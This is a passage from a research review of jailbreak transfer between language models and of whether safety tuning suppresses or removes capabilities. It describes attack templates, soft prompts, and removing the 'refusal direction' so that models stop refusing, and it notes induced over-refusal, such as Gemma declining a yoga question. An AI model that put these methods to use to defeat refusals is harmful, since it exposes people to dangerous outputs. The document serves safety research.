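Changing the pretraining run lowered agreement by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The data mattered more for how often a model failed. It accounted for about half of the variation in overall failure rate between models, although that share is very uncertain.

We can use the last column to estimate how far the overlap exceeds chance. Chang and colleagues call a failure reliable if the model fails to refuse the prompt at least 90% of the time. Their figures imply that a typical model failed reliably on about 22% of the prompts, so about 22% of one model's reliable failures would carry over to another by chance. Between models that shared neither a pretraining run nor data, 58.7% carried over, about 2.7 times as many. Even between models from the same pretraining run, only 75.0% did, or 3.5 times chance, partly because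 prompts near the cut-off can fall on either side of it by luck.

The models therefore roughly agreed on which prompts were harder to refuse. All of them tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to give way to the strongest attack templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker wraps around a request. To see what else the models had in common, the researchers took 1,212 prompts built from 91 templates and subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The remainder shows whether a particular template worked unusually well with a particular request. Agreement on that remainder, shown in the middle column of the table, stayed high for models from the same run and roughly halved for the rest.

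The failure sets were not nested. For two models that shared only their data, 13.2% of prompts reliably broke both and 17.0% reliably broke exactly one. If the sets were nested, one model would typically have more than twice as many reliable failures as the other, but average non-refusal rates ranged only from 46% to 51% on the dataset the researchers studied most closely. Outright reversals, where one model answered a prompt at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, were still rare, at 0.2% of prompts.

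These differences were large enough to change which attack looked best. Of the 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from a new pretraining run in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety-tuning examples changed. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a different run on the same data. The pattern of failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts was usually enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from.

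Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its failures. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from the same starting weights, with the text in the same order. In a short test of such repeats, tiny differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic had made the weights diverge from the first step. After safety tuning, models from the repeats agreed with models from the original at about 0.84, compared with 0.81 for different seeds and 0.98 for models built on the same base model.

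### How far the result reaches

Nearly half of the replies that the judge counted as non-refusals were refusals or incoherent text. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but the researchers estimated 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Such errors could inflate agreement between models from the same run, since those models write very similar replies and the judge may misclassify them in the same way. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Models from the same run still agreed more closely under these labels. Without correcting for noise, their agreement was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for models from different runs. The difference of 0.16 has a wide margin of error, from 0.04 to 0.29.

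Model size is a more serious limitation. The researchers used billion-parameter models, which are tiny by current standards, because repeating a full pretraining run on a larger model is so expensive. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only data also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where it was slightly larger, but these results don't establish whether it shrinks, grows or disappears in models hundreds of times bigger.

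The comparison is also uneven. Reordering the safety examples is a very small change, while a new pretraining run replaces every weight in the base model, so it would be surprising if reordering mattered more. Chang and colleagues therefore made a larger change to the safety tuning on one of the pretraining datasets. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections and changed nothing else.

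Among models tuned on the new examples, the pretraining run had about as large an effect as before, with a gap of 0.178. But agreement between models built on the same pretraining run with different safety examples was only 0.558, well below the 0.811 for models built on different runs with the same safety examples. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their claim about pretraining runs to cases where the safety tuning is fixed.

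Nearly all of that drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where agreement fell to 0.390. The original safety examples included training prompts from that collection, but the replacements did not. On prompts built from human-written templates, models from the same run agreed at 0.821 even with different safety examples, slightly more than models from different runs did with the same examples. So the safety data seems to matter most for attacks that resemble it, while the base model seems to matter more for other attacks.

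These results suggest that the boundary safety tuning creates between refused and answered requests depends on structure the model learned in pretraining. The same refusal examples lead to different boundaries in different base models, probably because the models differ in which requests they represent as similar to those examples. Suppression would produce this pattern. Partial removal might too, if what the tuning erased depended on how each base model had stored it, so refusal counts can't distinguish between the two.

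### When the model doesn't refuse but does no harm

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* studies four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, and its results differ greatly depending on whether they count all answers or only harmful ones. An automated search developed attacks against each model and kept the highest-scoring one for every combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The study ran the search three times per model and replayed each resulting set of attacks on the other three generations.

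The table gives figures from the November 2026 revision, with three of the generations as targets. The columns marked "harmful" show attack success rates.

| Target | Harmful: attacks developed on it | Harmful: plain requests | Harmful: attacks from other generations | Not refused: attacks from other generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 5.2% | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% |
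| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 11.3% | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% |

Attacks found on one generation often avoided a refusal from another, but they produced harmful answers only 1.4–7.9% of the time. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they succeeded less often than undisguised requests, though the comparison is rough because those requests covered a different mix of topics. Still, the search seems to have found little about one generation that was useful against another.

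These percentages include attacks that failed on the model they came from, so they are lower than transfer rates would be, but they can still be used to check for nesting. 12.3% of Gemma 4's own attacks succeeded on it. If Gemma 4's failures lay inside Gemma 3's, at least 12.3% of those attacks would also have worked on Gemma 3, but at most 6.7% did. At most 7.9% worked on Gemma 1, so Gemma 4's failures don't lie inside Gemma 1's either.

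This margin is weak evidence. The study didn't rerun the attacks on their own source model, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring attacks also keeps some that scored well because of judging errors. When a larger model judged 52 of the responses again, it confirmed only 34 of the 46 that the first judge had called harmful. The two judges agreed on refusal 96% of the time, but their agreement on harm had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also ran three searches per model, and Gemma 4's own rate varied between them from 7.5% to 14.8%.

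The first version of the study counted non-refusals as successes. By that measure, transfer between generations seemed to be 14–52%, and the low rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 suggested that Gemma 4's developers had made it more robust in general. By the stricter measure, transfer is low between all the generations, so the low rate into Gemma 4 is much weaker evidence of general robustness. The first version also reported statistically significant differences between generations, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.032. With three searches per model, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them completely separate the higher results from the lower ones. The smaller values came from a programming error.

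Non-refusals may transfer more easily than harmful answers because they are easier for an attack to produce. A model that doesn't recognise a disguised request may reply with something harmless, as the publisher's chatbot did when it remarked on the last chapter. To give a harmful answer, the model must also work out what the request means and know enough to answer it.

But the stricter measure doesn't always eliminate the overlap. When Chang and colleagues counted only harmful answers, agreement between models from different pretraining runs rose slightly, to 0.836 with the same data and 0.803 with different data. The contrast between the studies is probably due more to the origin of the attacks than to the measure. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same existing prompts, whereas the Gemma search tailored its attacks to one model at a time. Tailored attacks also transferred poorly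 in Meade and colleagues' experiments with triggers.

### Models that represent text alike

Angell and colleagues looked for a property of the models that would predict which ones share failures. They ran 10,329 attack inputs, built from 33 strategies and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then compared how the models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to its own in each model. Two models count as similar if a prompt tends to have the same neighbours in both.

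Their measure of transfer is how often an input that breaks the target has a higher average score on the source than an input that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance. A value of 1 means the source's scores perfectly separate the inputs that break the target from those that don't, as we would expect if inputs had the same order of difficulty for both models. Unlike a transfer rate, this measure doesn't automatically rise or fall with the number of attacks that break each model.

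No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, while transfer between less similar models varied widely. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But the researchers averaged the transfer scores in the two directions for every pair, because their measure of similarity has no direction. A pair scoring 0.95 one way and 0.65 the other would look the same as a pair scoring 0.80 both ways. The study therefore offers evidence about why models share failures, but not about why transfer is asymmetric.

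Models with similar representations often come from the same family and may also have had similar safety tuning, which could account for some of the correlation. Angell and colleagues help address this by retraining source models on the target's harmless answers. In one pair, this improved transfer and raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. The source may still have picked up something else from those answers that affects transfer, such as the target's style of responding.

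### Attacks on the input and attacks on the activations

Sharing failures doesn't require two models to have the same activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector of activations φ(x) and computes its output with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one network has activations φ(x) and weights w, and a second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any altered input that fools either network therefore also fools the other.

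Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the activations instead of changing the input. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. It is typically about √(2/(πd)) times as large as the effect on the first, where d is the number of entries in the vector. With 4,096 entries, that is a little over 1%.

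Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images fooled other classifiers nearly as often as the one they were made for, but changes to the activations rarely fooled the others, except sometimes at the first layer.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker inserts in place of word vectors. Soft prompts that broke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models. This evidence is weaker because the soft prompts varied greatly in strength even on the model they were developed on, and the researchers took the text attacks they used for comparison from earlier work on other models.

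Their explanation also accounts for a difference between image and text attacks on models that take both. Two earlier studies failed to make image attacks transfer between such models, but Gupta and colleagues found text attacks that transferred to some of them up to 100% of the time. In the models they tested, a separate component converts each picture into vectors before the language model receives it. These components differ so much between models that a doctored picture behaves like an attack on the activations.

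Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but a rotation accounts surprisingly well for one difference between Chang and colleagues' models. For each model, they found a direction in the activations whose deletion stopped most refusals. The directions from different pretraining runs were almost at right angles to each other, and deleting one run's direction from another run's model did almost nothing. After they rotated the direction to fit the second model's activations, deleting it had on average 90% of the effect of deleting the second model's own direction. This helps explain how models with such different activations can agree at 0.81 on which prompts break them. It also fits Angell and colleagues' results, because a rotation doesn't change any prompt's nearest neighbours.

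Attacks on the activations do transfer between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, giving them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made for one of these models often worked just as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between the models' activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was above 0.9 for every pair, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. The fine-tuning left the arrangement of the activations almost unchanged, but it lasted at most 800 steps, much less than a developer's full post-training.

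## Suppressed, removed or never learned

If every attack that breaks a tuned model also breaks its base model, safety tuning may have only added refusals and left the base model's abilities intact, or it may have erased most of those abilities. In the second case, the attacks that still worked would be those that elicit the remaining abilities, which the base model also has. To tell these cases apart, we need a definition of ability that an experiment can test.

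### What it takes to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testing this requires a set of queries and a condition for success. For the publisher's chatbot, the queries could be fifty ways of asking who killed Lord Ashby, and success would mean naming the gardener. A refusal doesn't count against the capability, because a model that refuses hasn't "tried" to answer.

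Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function its weights compute. System prompts, content filters and sampling settings are background conditions, so a filter that blocks the gardener's name doesn't change what the model can do. Safety tuning is harder to classify because it changes the weights.

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass in protective packing, which wouldn't break if struck but which most people would still call fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, and suppression works like one. Some philosophers argue that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing, but they agree that it would break if someone removed the packing and struck it.

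An object can also break without being fragile. The encyclopedia describes a styrofoam dish that doesn't break when struck, but the sound annoys a bystander so much that he tears it apart. Similarly, a chatbot might name the gardener only because a web search or the user's message supplied the name.

Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss the view that an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying. They argue that this view inherits problems from older ones. It still explains how a model can have an ability without showing it. For example, the publisher's chatbot may be disposed to name the gardener if it tries, but also disposed not to try when a reader asks.

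A chatbot like this has a suppressed ability. If tuning had removed the ability, the chatbot would have to learn the ending again. If the novel wasn't in the pretraining data, a chatbot never learned the ending and will fail to name the gardener however its developer tuned it. Testing the base model can help rule this out, although it may need some example questions and answers before it responds usefully.

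*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "capability suppression" more broadly than this report does, for any change that leaves a model unable to respond to certain queries, including complete removal of the capability.

### Elicitation and relearning

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show what it can do. The result depends on the effort, so a test should state its budget:

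E(M, B) = the best accuracy that testers reach on model M with methods costing at most B.

The budget could be measured in attempts, hours of work or computing power. A larger budget can only raise E. If E is well above what guessing would give, the model has the ability. If it isn't, the testers have learned only that they couldn't find the ability within that budget.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear stopping point. In one case it cites, researchers' extra effort improved scores on a hacking benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving models tools and letting them reason step by step.

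Fine-tuning complicates the test. With enough examples about the novel, the publisher could teach the ending to a chatbot that had never encountered it, and success would say nothing about what the chatbot knew before. The relearning test avoids this by comparing two costs:

R = C(tuned model) / C(model that never had the ability),

where C is the amount of training needed to reach a stated accuracy. R is close to 0 if tuning only suppressed the ability and close to 1 if it removed it. This is the DeepMind paper's "gold standard", written as a ratio. A value in between means that the model kept something that makes relearning easier.

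The second model takes the most work to obtain. The base model already has the ability, so somebody has to pretrain a similar model without the relevant data. An easier design tests only whether the lost knowledge can be recovered. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on between 5 and 1,000 examples of text almost unrelated to the knowledge they are supposed to have lost, such as Wikipedia articles. Knowledge that comes back can hardly have come from those examples, so it must have survived in the weights.

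*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a simpler division. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. If no prompt could bring out the gardener's name but a few training steps on Wikipedia restored it, this division would group the name with abilities the model never had, whereas the relearning test would classify it as suppressed.

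Researchers mostly expect safety tuning to suppress capabilities rather than remove them. Anwar and colleagues (2024) wrote that models keep undesirable capabilities and knowledge after safety fine-tuning. *Position*, a paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) on controlling capabilities separately from alignment, says that training on demonstrations or preferences mainly suppresses capabilities. They think even unlearning, training designed to remove knowledge, may leave traces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes unlearning as a way to suppress capabilities and lists more robust removal as a research goal.

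### The argument from asymmetric transfer

Asymmetric transfer seems to offer a shortcut to the same conclusion, without any retraining. The argument goes like this:

1. Attacks that break a tuned model also work on a less tuned one.
2. Attacks that break the less tuned model often fail on the tuned one.
3. They fail because the tuned model refuses.
4. Therefore, tuning added refusals and left competence alone.

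The first premise is trivially true if the less tuned model hardly ever refuses. If a base model answers 95% of harmful requests without any attack, then any attack that leaves the request readable will "transfer" to it at about 95%, even if the attack does nothing. Subtracting the success rate without the attack, as Meade and colleagues did with their triggers, corrects for this.

A successful attack on the weaker model also does not show that the model is competent. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of an attack developed for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, which is about 560 times smaller. OPT-125m can produce text that a judge labels unsafe, but that label is no reason to think the text would help anyone do harm.

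The second premise is an observation, and the Gray Swan competition supports it. The third premise is the weak one, because a model can also fail to give a harmful answer when it misunderstands the request or doesn't know enough. The Gemma models often responded to disguised requests with answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, give a clear case of an attack failing because the model misunderstood the requests. They rewrote ordinary test questions and harmful requests using a fixed rule that preserved the information in them. GPT-4.1 mini got 0% of the rewritten test questions right and gave harmful answers to 0% of the rewritten harmful requests. The second figure alone would have made the model look perfectly safe.

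The researchers then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model on rewritten text. The trained model scored between 53% and 90% on the three tests. It gave harmful answers to 74.3% of the rewritten requests, compared with 13.3% of the same requests in ordinary English. The model had been failing to read the rewritten requests, and once it could read them, it refused far fewer than it did in English.

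This training included some harmful examples, which may have taught the model to comply. But a smaller Llama 3 model trained only on harmless examples still answered 40.3% of the rewritten requests harmfully, compared with 1.7% of requests in ordinary English. Li and colleagues also deleted parts of the rewritten text to make it harder for a Llama 3 model to read. As the deletions increased from 5% to 40%, the model's score on a maths test fell from 62.0% to 1.3%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 0.7%. When they inserted stray characters instead, the test scores fell to almost zero but the judge still labelled 36.0% of the answers harmful, so that label is evidently a poor measure of competence.

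Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The two models would have to differ only in their tuning, which isn't so for models from different companies. And removal can produce exactly the same transfer rates as suppression. Suppose the publisher has 100 attack prompts, each about a different secret in the novel, and the base model answers all of them correctly. Now compare two kinds of tuning:

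- The tuning erases 60 of the secrets and suppresses the other 40, and ten of the prompts get past the refusals to secrets that survive.
- The tuning erases nothing and suppresses all 100 secrets, and ten of the prompts get past the refusals.

In both cases, all ten prompts that break the tuned model also break the base model, but only 10% of the prompts that break the base model break the tuned one. Asymmetric transfer therefore can't distinguish suppression from partial removal.

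The ten correct answers are better evidence than the transfer rates. If the tuned model gives a correct harmful answer, the ability survived tuning, at least for that item. This test needs no second model, but someone has to check that the answer is correct and that the model neither guessed it nor found it in the prompt. If the novel has twelve suspects, a chatbot that knows nothing about it will name the gardener about one time in twelve. Asking for the weapon and the room as well, with ten possibilities for each, reduces the chance of a lucky answer to one in 1,200.

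Those ten secrets are a biased sample, because attacks can only succeed on secrets that survived, so we can't safely generalise from them to the other 90. To estimate how much of the knowledge is left, the publisher would have to choose secrets at random and try equally hard to extract each one.

### Chatbots that refuse alike

Two hypothetical chatbots show the same pattern of refusals across all requests about the novel. The guarded chatbot knows the ending and has learned not to reveal it. The wiped chatbot used to know the ending, but tuning erased that knowledge and then taught the chatbot the same refusals. For comparison, the publisher adds an untaught chatbot, which never read the novel but went through the same refusal training. The table gives invented results for all three.

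| Measurement | Guarded | Wiped | Untaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacks that get an answer | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct answers among those 20 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answers to permitted questions under the same 20 attacks | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct answers after training on other novels | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Examples from the novel needed to reach 90% | 5 | 390 | 400 |

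The first two rows contain everything a study of refusals would record, and they are the same for all three chatbots. If the same 20 attacks work on each chatbot, every transfer rate is 100%. A judge that doesn't know the book can't tell the chatbots apart either.

Checking the answers against the book separates the guarded chatbot from the other two. But the guarded chatbot got six of its 20 answers wrong, which might mean that tuning had erased part of its knowledge. The publisher can test this by using the same attacks to ask about another novel that all three chatbots know and are free to discuss. The guarded chatbot also gets 14 out of 20 right on that novel, so the attacks probably caused the errors.

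The publisher could also avoid the refusals by reading the probability each chatbot assigns to each suspect's name. If the guarded chatbot gives the gardener a much higher probability than the other suspects, it has the information even if its replies never name the gardener. An even spread would be less conclusive, because tuning could have lowered the probability of the right name without erasing the information.

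The wiped chatbot differs little from the untaught one. It needs 390 examples and the untaught one needs 400, so R is 0.98 and removal is a fair description. If the wiped chatbot had needed only 40, R would have been 0.1, and most of the ending would still have been in the weights even though every earlier test had missed it. R is about 0.01 for the guarded chatbot, and real models trained to refuse seem closer to this case. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), such models recovered hidden information almost completely within a few training steps.

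### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, carried out part of this thought experiment on real models. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used attacks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. Because they had made the models refuse a subject with known answers, they could compare each one with its own earlier version. They defined the loss as

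jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy,

counting only the questions that the attacked model didn't refuse.

Of the eight attacks Nikolić and colleagues tried, the most damaging reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while the least damaging reduced it little or not at all. How often an attack got past refusals didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. They infer from the least damaging attacks that the refusal training had itself done little damage. They are right to rely on these attacks, because one attack that restores the original accuracy is enough to show that the model still had the ability.

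Only some of their experiments bear on tuning, though. In some, the refusals came from an instruction in the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and so couldn't have removed anything. In the others, the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusals, and the 70-billion-parameter version then refused 95.5% of school maths problems. The evidence that this version kept its ability comes mainly from fine-tuning it again on questions with proper answers. That training might have taught it some maths, and the researchers had no model that had never learned maths to compare it with. Even so, the model is much more likely to have recovered its old ability than to have learned school maths afresh.

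They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals by rewording maths problems to mention things like bombs and drugs. Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Attacks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention unicorns and potions. So a model can refuse a problem it is able to solve. But developers have no reason to erase arithmetic during safety tuning, so we can't infer from this result what happens to knowledge they might want to erase.

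In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a larger study of the same loss of capability. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. For each attack, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before answering.

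| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, without and with attacks | Loss | Opus 4.6, without and with attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
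| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from CloningScenarios, without which its average loss would be about 3.5%. Judging by the scores, this benchmark seems to have only 33 questions, so each is worth three percentage points. For Haiku 4.5, the percentages understate the damage, because a model that can't read a question can still guess. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Measured from that level, Haiku's loss on WMDP Bio is 47% rather than 33%.

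Weaker models lost more accuracy largely because they couldn't decode the input. Many of the attacks disguise the text of a question. When Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models, accuracy closely tracked how well the model had recovered the original text.

The attacks impaired recall less than reasoning. Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning before answering hardly helps, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where it adds about 25 points. With five benchmarks this is only suggestive, and reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning adds 33 points for Opus 4.6 on both GPQA Diamond and CloningScenarios, yet the attacks lowered its score by 6% on GPQA Diamond and 25% on CloningScenarios. Input length may also have mattered, since the typical attack added about 16,000 tokens to a cloning question and about 2,200 to a GPQA question.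 In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where the model worked as an agent, nine of the attacks lowered performance by an average of 40%. That test used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, so the loss probably had little to do with refusals.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether better models lose less. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that the loss shrank as models improved. Differences between the attacks may explain this. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that preserve the question, so a sufficiently capable model can still work out what is being asked. In the most damaging attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, another language model rephrased the request. That model was told not to change the question itself, but any detail it dropped would have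 been unavailable to the target model, whatever its size. The studies' figures of 92% and 33.1% aren't directly comparable, since the first is the loss from the worst attack and the second is an average over 28 attacks.

In a transfer matrix, an attack that works on a strong model may fail on a weak one because the weak model can't follow it. These cases would hide some of the overlap between what the two models can be made to do, so their failure sets would look less nested than if attacks failed only because of refusals.

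Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude models lose when a question is wrapped in an attack. They compared each tuned model with itself, with and without the attack, on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. This comparison doesn't show what safety tuning did to the models. If tuning had erased a tenth of a model's biology knowledge, both scores would have fallen and the relative loss might have stayed the same. One of their attacks got 92–100% of a set of harmful requests past Anthropic's classifiers, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it. But those classifiers are separate programs that screen the conversation, so this result is evidence about the classifiers and not about the model's weights.

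To measure the effect of safety tuning, researchers would need to give the same questions to a version of the model from before the tuning. For closed models, only the developer has that version. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give access to such versions so that researchers can repeat the comparison on tasks that are actually dangerous.

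## The refusal direction before and after safety tuning

For many open-weight models, researchers can download both the base and tuned versions and compare their activations on the same request. Much of this work concerns the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ. If the direction appears only during safety tuning, tuning must have built something new, but if the base model already has it, tuning may only have linked refusal to a distinction the model could already make.

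### Subtracting one average from another

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

r = μ − ν.

Here μ is the average for the harmful requests and ν is the average for the harmless ones, at the same layer and token position. The token is one of those that the chat format adds after the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started its reply.

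Suppose the activations of the publisher's chatbot had two entries instead of thousands. It refuses two of the four requests below and answers the other two.

| Request | Activation | Position along the direction | Activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who killed Lord Ashby? (refused) | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| How does the novel end? (refused) | (6, 6) | 8.4 | (0.96, −0.72) |
| Who wrote the novel? (answered) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
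| How long is the novel? (answered) | (3, 3) | 4.2 | (0.48, −0.36) |

The refused requests average (5, 6) and the answered ones (2, 2), so r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The third column is h · r̂, where h is the activation. To remove the direction, a researcher subtracts that component:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂.

Both groups then have the same average, (0.32, −0.24). To add the direction, the researcher computes h + r instead, which moves "Who wrote the novel?" from (1, 1) to (4, 5), next to the refused requests.

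Removal deletes half the information in this example because the vector has only two dimensions. In a vector with 4,096 entries, it deletes one dimension and leaves 4,095, so a model that encodes the gardener's guilt in the remaining dimensions would still have that information.

### Testing whether the direction causes refusals

The difference between the averages could be a by-product of refusal that has no effect on the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested this by altering it and checking whether the replies changed in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they calculated a candidate direction at every layer and position from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and kept the one that worked best on another 32 of each.

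The models normally refused nearly all of a separate set of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made refusals much rarer. For Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of responses that a judge labelled unsafe rose from 3% to 85%. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying the poses might strain the body.

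So the direction helps cause refusals, but it isn't always the only thing that prevents harmful answers. On another set of 159 requests, removing it from Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models' success rates hardly differed between the two conditions.

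To measure general ability, the researchers made the removal permanent and gave the models standard tests. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K has school maths problems, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. These are the scores for the largest model in each family, before and after removal.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7, 51.8 | 32.0, 31.3 | 47.1, 44.7 |
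| Yi 34B | 74.9, 73.5 | 65.0, 65.5 | 55.4, 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0, 63.1 | 53.0, 54.5 | 52.8, 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9, 79.8 | 91.2, 90.8 | 61.8, 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2, 76.5 | 75.5, 76.3 | 56.4, 55.0 |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model's score fell. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions include conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what the models refuse. On the other benchmarks the models lost little, much less than under most of the attacks Nikolić and colleagues tried. Arditi and colleagues' comparison, like Zhu and colleagues', leaves out the base model.

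The refusal direction also partly explains how some attacks work. Arditi and colleagues found a string of tokens that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests, and compared it with random strings of the same length. The attack string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction almost to the level seen for harmless requests, while random strings left it large. With the attack string, the parts of the network that normally contribute most to this component shifted their attention from the request to the string. The result comes from one attack string on one small model, so other attacks may work differently.

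### Base models that refuse

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether safety tuning creates the refusal direction. They took the direction from each of four chat models and measured how closely the matching base model's activations aligned with it. The alignment was much closer for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the chat models showed a similar pattern. They concluded that the direction exists before safety tuning, and that tuning repurposes it for refusal.

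This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the base models' activations. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent something like harm or danger. A base model trained on crime reports and forum rules would probably learn to represent harmfulness, whether or not it refuses requests. According to the appendix, base models don't refuse harmful requests.

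Some base models already refuse harmful requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on 2024 experiments with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Given 100 harmful requests formatted as messages to an assistant, the base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. In Gemma and Qwen, adding the refusal direction from either the base or the chat model to the base model raised its refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and removing the direction nearly eliminated them. This is better evidence of reuse than the appendix provides, because the direction changed the base models' behavior.

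The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. It refused about half of the requests, bluntly and often by claiming that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but removing one didn't stop it from refusing. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not.

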